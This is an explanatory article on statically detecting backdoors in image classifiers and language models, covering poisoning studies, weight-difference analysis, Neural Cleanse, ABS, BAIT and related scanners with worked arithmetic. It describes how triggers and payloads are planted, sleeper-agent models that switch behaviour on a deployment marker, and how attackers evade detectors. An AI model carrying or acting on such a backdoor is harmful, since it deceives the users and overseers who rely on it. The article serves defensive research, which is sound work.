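# Static analysis for backdoor detection in neural networks: inspecting neurons, gradients, weights and model versions

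## What a backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network, known as the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, known as the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as one without a backdoor. Defenders use static analysis to look for backdoors in a finished model by examining its parameters, and computations on them, before any triggered input has turned up in use.

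The standard image example is still the one in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a detector on photographs of US traffic signs, plus altered copies that showed a stop sign with a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

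In a language model, the trigger is text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training data included some documents in which a trigger phrase came just before a run of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The models wrote coherent text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it. A hundred such documents did not reliably produce this behavior, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

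A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, not only an odd string or sticker. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians and treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. In a language model, the trigger can be the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training cutoff. Payloads also vary. The "sleeper agent" models answer normally until a deployment marker appears, then give a fixed reply. Other payloads can slant otherwise useful answers or make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

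### How a backdoor gets in, and why tests miss it

Both worked examples use data poisoning. The attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, and ordinary training then teaches the model the link between trigger and payload. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US programme that ran blind tests of detectors on clean and poisoned models, also describes a method that needs almost no data. An attacker who has the model can directly edit its weights, the numbers that training sets. One editing method used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts on language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The payload often appeared on nearly all triggered inputs, with a negligible drop in normal performance. An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, but a buyer can compare the network definition with the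 published design, so Reese and colleagues treat that as easier to catch.

A defender may have paid someone else to train the model, downloaded it from a public repository, or trained it in-house on text from the open web. In each case, the defender cannot fully account for how the model was trained. They do not know whether it has a backdoor, or what the trigger and payload would be. If it has one, the attacker chose the trigger and payload and wants the model to pass inspection.

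A backdoored model can easily pass the usual inspection. Gu and colleagues assume that the user accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data, and that the attacker plans for this test. The held-out data contain no triggers, so the score measures only the behaviour that the attacker left unchanged. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token phrases.

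Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. After Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data can survive a clean pipeline of later training, and that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal it.

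Reese and colleagues ran their programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This result is mildly reassuring, but the detectors have known gaps. It also means almost everything known about detection comes from backdoors researchers planted themselves.

### Weights, neurons and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

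a = φ(Wx + b)

The entries of W are the weights. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, whose output is called its activation. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, then adds the constant and applies φ. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

A backdoor in a standard architecture has to be somewhere in the weights, and sometimes it shows in single neurons. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in a late layer of a backdoored sign detector, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. They also found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in a simpler network for handwritten digits, but found none when they looked in the sign detector. The place to look therefore differs even between two image models with similar backdoors.

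A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the model's output, or its error on an example, changes as that number rises slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A defender can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and use it to find input changes that push the model towards a chosen output. Using gradients this way to look for a trigger is called trigger inversion.

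Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset, to give it a new skill or style. The original is called the base model, and the fine-tuned model under inspection is called the suspect model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead leaves the base weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the layer uses W + BA (up to a scaling constant). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter stores only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. People share adapters as small separate files, which can contain a backdoor just as a full model can.

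### What the defender holds

Backdoor defences differ in what they examine. Data filtering looks for poisoned examples in the training set, which the buyer of a finished model seldom has. Even the developer may struggle to filter the data. IARPA calls the vast public datasets used to train modern models impractical to secure or monitor. Input monitoring flags suspicious inputs while the model is in service, so it can catch a trigger only when somebody uses it. Static analysis inspects the model itself, after training and before use.

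A method can combine static analysis with monitoring. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes directions from the suspect model's weights, which is static analysis, and then flags live inputs whose activations line up unusually with those directions, which is monitoring.

Weights-only analysis is a stricter form of static analysis that never runs the suspect model on any input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, argues for it on security grounds, because running the suspect means executing an untrusted artefact that may do something unwanted on an input nobody has guessed. Khilar's method runs only the trusted base model. Many other static methods gain information by running the suspect on a handful of clean inputs or on ordinary text. If a defender can run the suspect in an isolated environment, the information lost by not running it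 may outweigh the added security.

The table lists what each kind of method usually needs. All of them need the suspect model's weights except output comparison, which can work with only the scores the model gives to each possible next token.

| Kind of method | Runs the suspect? | Clean inputs | Base model | Clean reference models | Labelled backdoored models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
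| Trigger inversion | yes | usually a few | no | no | no |
| Testing single neurons | yes | a few | no | no | no |
| Outlier test on final-layer weights | no | no | no | no | no |
| Classifier trained on weights | no | no | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Weight difference, read directly | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Weight difference, scored against clean fine-tunes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison of activations or outputs | yes | ordinary text | yes | no | no |

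The last two columns, clean reference models and labelled backdoored models, are easy to underestimate. Clean reference models are known to be harmless and show what normal weights, or normal changes to weights, look like. A defender can make them by fine-tuning the base model a few times. Labelled backdoored models are harder to get, since a trained classifier needs many of them, and one trained on a single family of planted backdoors may not recognise another. Trigger inversion has a further requirement that the columns do not show. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the search needs a target output, so the defender must know the payload or try the candidates one by one.

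A defender who has the base model can compare the suspect model with it. Reese and colleagues found that detection was significantly easier when every test model was fine-tuned from the same base, because detectors could probe the change from that base for odd behaviour. But this comparison assumes that the base is clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, both models may contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other can remove the evidence.

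A file hash cannot replace the comparison. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. If it matches the one the publisher posted, the download is the file the publisher meant to release, but the model may have had a backdoor from the start. If it does not match, the file has changed, but the hash does not show how, because an honest fine-tune, a malicious one and a single altered weight all produce new, unrelated hashes.

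### Reading a weight difference

To find out what changed, a defender subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix, which gives the weight difference, ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan start from the fact that, for the same input activations a, the suspect matrix's output differs from the base's by exactly ΔW·a. ΔW therefore contains every change that fine-tuning made to that matrix.

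It is also a grid of perhaps millions of small numbers, which no one can read directly. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple pieces, with the largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, the vector v is a pattern in the incoming activations, u is the direction that the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. The u vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. A LoRA adapter of rank eight has at most eight such pieces per matrix. A full fine-tune can have thousands, though the few with the largest σ may account for much of the change.

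A toy case with two inputs and two outputs shows the arithmetic. Say the base matrix has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.2), and the suspect's has rows (1.5, 0.3) and (1.5, 1.4). Then ΔW has rows (1.2, 0.4) and (1.1, 1.2), and its decomposition is:

| Piece | σ | v (input pattern) | u (output direction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

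Feeding the pattern (0.8, 0.6) into ΔW gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice u₁. Feeding in (−0.6, 0.8) gives only (−0.4, 0.3). Piece 1 accounts for 94% of the change, measured by the sum of squared entries, so a defender would look at u₁ first.

In a language model it is often possible to turn u into words. The layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, pass along a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales this list (the step written "norm" below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to a vector h from the middle of the network:

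logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the same projection to the u vectors of ΔW but omit the softmax, which does not change the ranking. This works for matrices that write into the residual stream, because their u vectors are directions in that stream. The v vectors of those matrices describe patterns over hidden neurons, so the projection does not apply to them.

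In the toy case, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with unembedding rows "whale" (0.5, 1.0), "tax" (1.0, −0.5), "blue" (−0.5, 0.5) and "the" (−1.0, 0). Without the rescaling, the score of "whale" for u₁ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.1. "Tax" gets 0.2, "blue" 0.1 and "the" −0.6. The largest change from fine-tuning therefore pushes the model towards "whale", which would be strange in a model sold as a tax assistant. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged, so the defender also has to read −u₁, where "the" scores highest.

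Readouts from real models are harder to interpret. The logit lens ignores the later layers, which can rotate a direction from a middle layer, amplify it and mix it with others before it reaches the output. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Also, a large singular value marks a large change, which need not be malicious. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular instruction-tuned models, the leading directions pointed to things like emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

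### Scoring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. It measures how well the backdoor works, not how well a detector finds it. Researchers report it alongside clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, because a backdoor that badly damaged that performance would be easy to notice. Hu and colleagues run each triggered prompt 32 times and count a success if the payload appears at least once, which gives a higher ASR than a single attempt would. Souly and colleagues also test phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how specific the backdoor is to the exact trigger.

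A detector usually gives each model a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold the user picks. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose four clean models score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four backdoored ones score 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four backdoored models and one of the four clean ones, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags all four backdoored models, but also two clean ones.

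AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Here the backdoored model scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairings, so the AUC is 0.875. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

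A detector with a good AUC can still raise far more false alarms than it finds backdoors. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would find nine of the ten and raise about a hundred false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan report their rates over prompts sent to a running model, so their false positive rate below 1% means that fewer than one in a hundred harmless prompts sets off the alarm. It does not measure how many harmless models a scanner would reject.

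## Neural Cleanse: using gradients to search for a trigger

A defender who has an image classifier and some clean images can use gradients to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues built a complete backdoor test on this idea, and most trigger-inversion methods over the next few years followed the same approach.

Neural Cleanse relies on a side effect of backdoors. The attacker wants a small sticker to make the model assign pictures of any class to one chosen class, the target class. In a backdoored model, a small change is therefore enough to move any picture into the target class. Without a backdoor targeting cats, it should take a much larger change to make the model label every dog, ship and truck as a cat. Neural Cleanse measures the smallest change that works for each class and flags any class that needs a much smaller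 change than the others.

If a 4 × 4 square sets off the backdoor, the smallest change that works cannot be larger than that square. The method also assumes that clean classes need much larger changes. This is expected but not guaranteed, and the method fails when the changes are similar in size.

### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ is a picture that holds the trigger's colours, and the mask m is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Together they turn a clean picture x into

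x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with mask value 0 keeps its own colour, one with value 1 takes the pattern's colour, and one with value 0.5 gets an even blend. The mask allows values between 0 and 1 because gradient steps change it a little at a time, though a mask of only zeros and ones would be closer to a real sticker.

For a model f and a class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over the clean pictures,

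ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is the model's error when t is treated as the right answer for every picture, so it is small when the candidate trigger works. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's entries, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a size of 16. The constant λ sets how much a small mask matters compared with a reliable trigger. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search to keep the candidate working on more than 99% of the pictures. The defender runs the search once for each class and gets one mask size from each run.

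### Deciding which class is an outlier

To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

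Suppose a model has five classes with mask sizes 80, 90, 100, 110 and 20. The median is 90. The distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 70, and their median is 10, which scales to 14.8. The class with size 20 therefore has an index of 70 / 14.8, or about 4.7, well above the threshold. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed this class, because its small mask inflates the standard deviation to 31.6. That puts the mask only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean of 80.

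The test needs several classes. With only two, both sizes are equally far from the median, and the index is always 0.67.

A normally distributed size has less than a 0.3% chance of falling far enough from the median to give an index above 3. Wang and colleagues treat such an index as a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected, but the rarity of an extreme size doesn't show how many flagged models have backdoors.

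### Results on the first models

The researchers tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four of the backdoored models themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and poisoning 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from another research group, which designed its triggers to excite particular neurons. The table gives each trigger's size as the sum of its mask entries.

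| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Clean classes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

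All six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2, a perfect score on a small sample. Neural Cleanse also picked out the right target class every time, though in two models it flagged clean classes as well. The 23 false flags in the YouTube model are not surprising. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold, which is 29 out of 1,283. (The clean version of that model had none.)

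A recovered trigger is not always the attacker's trigger. In the first four models in the table, it was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the two Trojan models, it was in a different part of the picture and about a tenth of the original's size, yet it still set off the backdoor. The recovered triggers were good enough to repair all six models. After one round of training on pictures that carried the recovered trigger and their correct labels, the original trigger's ASR was at most 6.7% in each model.

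### Where the search fails

Wang and colleagues found several of Neural Cleanse's limits themselves. In the traffic-sign model, which takes images 32 pixels wide, the target class no longer stood out once the planted square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. When a model has more classes, its clean classes need larger masks, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison.

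Diffuse triggers are even harder to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes triggers that restyle or slightly warp the whole picture. A mask for such a trigger would have to cover almost every pixel, and no fixed pattern can reproduce a change that depends on the original picture.

The search is also designed for triggers that work on inputs from every class. Finding a trigger that affects only one source class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on digits in the Neural Cleanse experiments, but it takes far longer on models with many classes. One search on the YouTube model took 14.6 seconds, so searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Abandoning unpromising classes early cut that to 1.3 hours. The same model has 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds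 each.

The outlier test works only when most classes are clean. In the traffic-sign model, it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers, even though the infected classes still had smaller masks than all the others.

For anyone scanning a public repository, false alarms on clean models are a bigger problem. A clean model can have shortcuts that nobody planted. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, so that the glasses alone can make the model name that person. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse finding a near-perfect trigger for "airplane", a class with no backdoor. The trigger looked like an airplane. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit them, but they are not evidence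 of tampering.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured how often this happens. They trained ten clean models on each of three image datasets and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each. The method raised a false alarm in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 38% on traffic signs and 90% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it detected 90% of BadNets backdoors but only 26% of those with a warping trigger.

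### Successors for images

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the natural shortcuts from the search by penalizing candidate triggers whose effect inside the model resembles the ordinary features of the class under test. An airplane-shaped trigger for "airplane", for example, scores badly. With the penalty, Neural Cleanse detected 54% of the warping backdoors on CIFAR-10, but its false-alarm rate hardly improved, at 30% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet. The penalty worked better in a different detector, which searches for an input that makes the model unusually confident in one class. With the penalty, that detector had false-alarm rates between 4% and 14% on the three datasets.

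Wang, Mei and colleagues searched for triggers in features, the activations in a late layer, instead of in pixels. They had noticed that a trigger can look different in every picture and still push a few of these activations to nearly the same values. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for a mask and pattern over the activations while training a small network to alter the pictures. The altered picture must stay close to the original, the masked activations must be nearly equal across pictures, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the trigger it finds works on more than 80% of pictures, so it needs no outlier test.

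Average accuracy was 93%. For triggers that vary from image to image, FeatureRE classified 95% of 40 CIFAR-10 models correctly, compared with 58% for the best of four earlier inversion methods. An attacker who knew the method reduced its accuracy to 65%. Results like these also depend on how strong the planted backdoors are. UNICORN, a later method in the same family, originally detected 95% of BadNets backdoors. When Yang and colleagues tested it on weaker ones, it detected 54% and raised false alarms in 48% of runs on clean models.

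*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2024) introduces TRODO, a method that avoids searching class by class. It starts with pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, such as badly distorted photographs, on which a classifier should be unsure. It then uses gradients to adjust each picture slightly so that the model becomes more confident in any one class. Backdoor training tends to leave regions of input space where the model is confident without good reason, so this adjustment raises confidence more in a backdoored model than in a clean one. TRODO uses a known clean model to set the threshold for flagging a backdoor.

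The researchers tested TRODO on five image datasets, with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. When the trigger sent every class to a single target, TRODO classified 90.7% of the models correctly, compared with 55.0% for Neural Cleanse and 63.1% for Artificial Brain Stimulation, which starts from individual neurons. When the trigger sent each class to a different target, so that no class stood out, TRODO scored 87.5% and Neural Cleanse 23.1%. Neural Cleanse could score that far below chance only if it flagged more than half of the clean models, so its settings in this test may partly explain the result.

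TRODO is also fast, taking about two and a half minutes per model on the first TrojAI image models, compared with nearly ten for Neural Cleanse. However, TRODO gives the defender only a score, with no trigger or target class to examine.

### Text: discrete inputs and unknown outputs

Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their blind tests, but it is hard to apply to language models. A pixel can change slightly and still give a valid image, whereas there are no values in between tokens. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A defender can use gradients to search among embeddings, but the search may end at one that matches no real token. There are also far too many real phrases to try one by one.

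Natural shortcuts are everywhere in text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, trained a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", with "positive" as the target. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. To get past the ordinary praise, they score a candidate z for class t with a text version of the image penalty:

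J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M is the model's average probability for the correct label minus its probability for t, so a low value means z works well. C measures how closely the shift that z causes inside the model points towards ordinary examples of t. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower scores rank higher, so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" drops to 2,354th. The search then builds longer phrases one token at a time from the 20 best candidates.

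On four-billion-parameter models that sort questions into seven topics, this search found the backdoor and its target class in nine or ten of every ten backdoored models and flagged one of ten clean ones. In two sets of ten models with the three-token trigger, it recovered 25 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens, compared with 5 and 8 without the penalty. The search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes, or nearly a day, on a two-class model with 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches in embedding space took 20 minutes but cannot return the trigger. Neither version detected a trigger designed to defeat the penalty.

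CSO-LLM also needs a model that answers with one of a few fixed labels, so that the defender can test each label in turn. A chatbot can answer with any text, so the defender would have to search for the payload as well as the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10³¹ sequences. When they searched for trigger and payload together on a backdoored model, four search methods were all stuck at an error of around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and payload gave 0.1.

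BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model trained to output a fixed payload tends to continue it when given the first few words, even without the trigger. Ordinary answers almost never begin with those words, so the model has learned how to continue them mostly from the poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. If 1% of the training data is poisoned and the backdoor reproduces a ten-token payload with probability 0.8, each next payload token should have an average probability of at least 0.78.

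BAIT starts the answer to 20 harmless prompts with each token in the vocabulary in turn, then follows the most likely continuation. If the prediction of the next token is very uncertain, the scan drops that starting token. If it is moderately uncertain, the scan looks one token further ahead. In one model the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the probability of "are" was 0.26 and that of "have" only 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so the scan chose "have". BAIT flags a model if any sequence has an average token probability above 0.9.

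Across the main set of 122 open models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods that the researchers had adapted to language models. Scans took 13 minutes on average, and up to about an hour and a half for the largest models in a separate test. Because BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not weights or gradients, it also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the three payloads exactly.

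An attacker who knew how BAIT works could evade it, but the resulting backdoored model lost about a third of its performance on ordinary prompts and produced the payload without the trigger in roughly one case in ten. BAIT's main limit is that it looks for a payload with fixed wording. A backdoor that slants answers or inserts insecure code may never produce the same sentence twice, so there is no single sequence to find. BAIT could also produce false positives, since a clean model trained to repeat a stock disclaimer might score high for the same reason as a backdoored one.

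## Artificial Brain Stimulation: testing how single neurons sway the output

Neural Cleanse searches over pictures and checks only the model's output, so it can mistake an ordinary feature for a planted trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to label any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane, then ran Neural Cleanse on it. Depending on the random starting point, the search ended close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and at something like a wing the other 40%. Their scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), uses the network's inner neurons to guide the search.

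Poisoning makes the trigger a strong feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues expect one inner neuron, or a small set of them, to represent this feature. If so, setting such a neuron to the value it takes when the trigger is present should make the network classify a clean picture as the target class.

### Changing one neuron at a time

ABS needs the model and one clean picture per class. It runs a picture through the model and records every activation. Then it picks a neuron and keeps the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values. It sets the chosen neuron to each value x in a range and runs the remaining layers each time. This gives a curve Zᵢ(x) for each class i, showing the class's score as a function of that neuron's activation.

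Many networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In such a network, each curve is a chain of straight segments, and a program can work out exactly where they join. But the number of segments can multiply with every layer, and the exact method took hours on a complex model. ABS therefore samples points along the curve. If three neighbouring points are not on a line, it samples more between them, because a narrow peak may lie there.

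The table shows what the curves might look like for two neurons, α and β, and one photo of an airplane. The recorded values were 20 for α and 0 for β. The "car" scores for α at 20 and 70 come from an illustration by Liu and colleagues, and the other scores are invented.

| Value the neuron is set to | "car" score, changing α | "truck" score, changing α | "car" score, changing β | "truck" score, changing β |
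| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Neuron α can raise "car" by 1.1 and never raises "truck". Neuron β raises both by 0.7, so it may respond to something cars and trucks share, such as wheels. ABS scores a neuron by its largest rise for any class minus its second-largest, which gives 1.1 for α and 0 for β. A backdoor neuron should work whatever is in the picture, so ABS counts only the neuron's smallest rise for each class across all the pictures tested. If α raised "car" by just 0.1 on another photo, its score would drop to 0.1.

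A high score can be misleading, because there may be no real input that pushes the neuron to the peak of its curve. In a backdoored digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron with similar curves. No input pushed the ordinary neuron above 1.8, and at that value it had no effect, but an input with the trigger pushed the backdoor neuron to 10.4.

ABS therefore takes the ten highest-scoring neurons and runs a trigger inversion for each, looking for a pattern and a mask that minimise

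w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the chosen neuron) + w₃ · (size of the mask)

The constants w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters. Ordinary neurons respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so it is hard to excite one without affecting other neurons, but a backdoor neuron should respond to its trigger with little change in the others. ABS uses 30% of the clean pictures for this search and stamps the recovered pattern on the rest. The recovered trigger's ASR is the share of these stamped pictures that switch to the target class. ABS flags the model if this ASR is unusually high compared with those from 100 random neurons.

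### Results on 321 test models and 30 public ones

Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six image datasets. The triggers included coloured patches, faint patterns over the whole picture and two Instagram filters. The recovered trigger's ASR was most often 100%, but fell as low as 77% for some triggers and types of model. The highest ASR from a clean model was between 5% and 80%, depending on the dataset and architecture. The gap was narrowest on CIFAR-10, where the highest ASR for clean models was 80% and the lowest for backdoored models was 90%.

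Liu and colleagues report a "detection rate" above 90% in most cases, but this is the average ASR of the recovered triggers. They do not report how many models the full decision rule classified correctly. For Neural Cleanse, the figure in the same comparison is the share of backdoored models in which it named the right target class. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with patches and faint patterns as triggers, that share was 60% to 100% when Neural Cleanse had the whole training set and at most 33% when it had one picture per class. The two rates measure different things, so the size of ABS's lead is unclear. In later single-target tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, ABS's lead was only about eight percentage points.

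Like Neural Cleanse, ABS has trouble with natural shortcuts. In the clean CIFAR-10 models with the highest scores, the recovered patterns looked like antlers, which most deer in that dataset have, and made the models classify other pictures as deer.

The researchers also scanned 30 models from a public repository, half for estimating age and half for gender. In one age model, the recovered pattern moved 88% of 1,000 test faces into the 25–32 group, while the next-highest rate among the age models was 57%. They called this model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but had no way to confirm a backdoor. One gender model reached 86%, but others came close.

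ABS can find larger patches than Neural Cleanse can if the defender allows a large enough mask. When the real patch covered 14% of the picture and the mask was limited to 6%, the recovered triggers had an ASR of 33%. Raising the limit to 14% increased the ASR to 85%. Speed depends mainly on the number of neurons. A face-recognition model with 2,622 classes took about five hours, nearly all of it spent changing neurons one at a time.

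### When one neuron is not enough

ABS works only if at least one neuron can raise the output for the target class by itself. In these models, an average of two to eight of the ten candidate neurons could do so, depending on the type of model. The backdoors therefore involved several neurons, but any one of them was enough to find a working trigger, and searching with all of them together did not find a better one. A backdoor that needs many neurons to act together would be a harder test.

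Liu and colleagues tried to build such backdoors on CIFAR-10 while keeping the models reasonably accurate. ABS still detected them all, but it had to run the trigger search on 40 neurons instead of ten. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could break the one-neuron assumption.

Testing groups of neurons directly soon becomes impractical. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 4,810 neurons by the count of Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They form 11.6 million pairs and 18.5 billion triples. (If an attacker edited a few neurons by hand, a defender with the base model can instead look for the edits by comparing weights.)

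### Changing the weights of every neuron at once

Wu and Wang use gradients to choose the combination. They change the weights instead of setting activations, and they change all the neurons together. Each neuron gets two adjustable numbers, δ for its weights w and ξ for its constant b, so its activation becomes

a = φ((1 + δ)w·x + (1 + ξ)b)

δ and ξ must both stay between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.4, for example, no weight can change by more than 40%. The method then takes gradient steps on clean pictures to search for the values that raise the model's error the most.

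Small changes like these can activate a neuron that is normally almost inactive. Suppose the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs is 1.0 and its constant is −0.9, so its output is 0.1. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the constant by 40% raises the output to 1.4 − 0.54 = 0.86, more than eight times as much. If this neuron carries a backdoor, the model may produce the payload on a clean picture.

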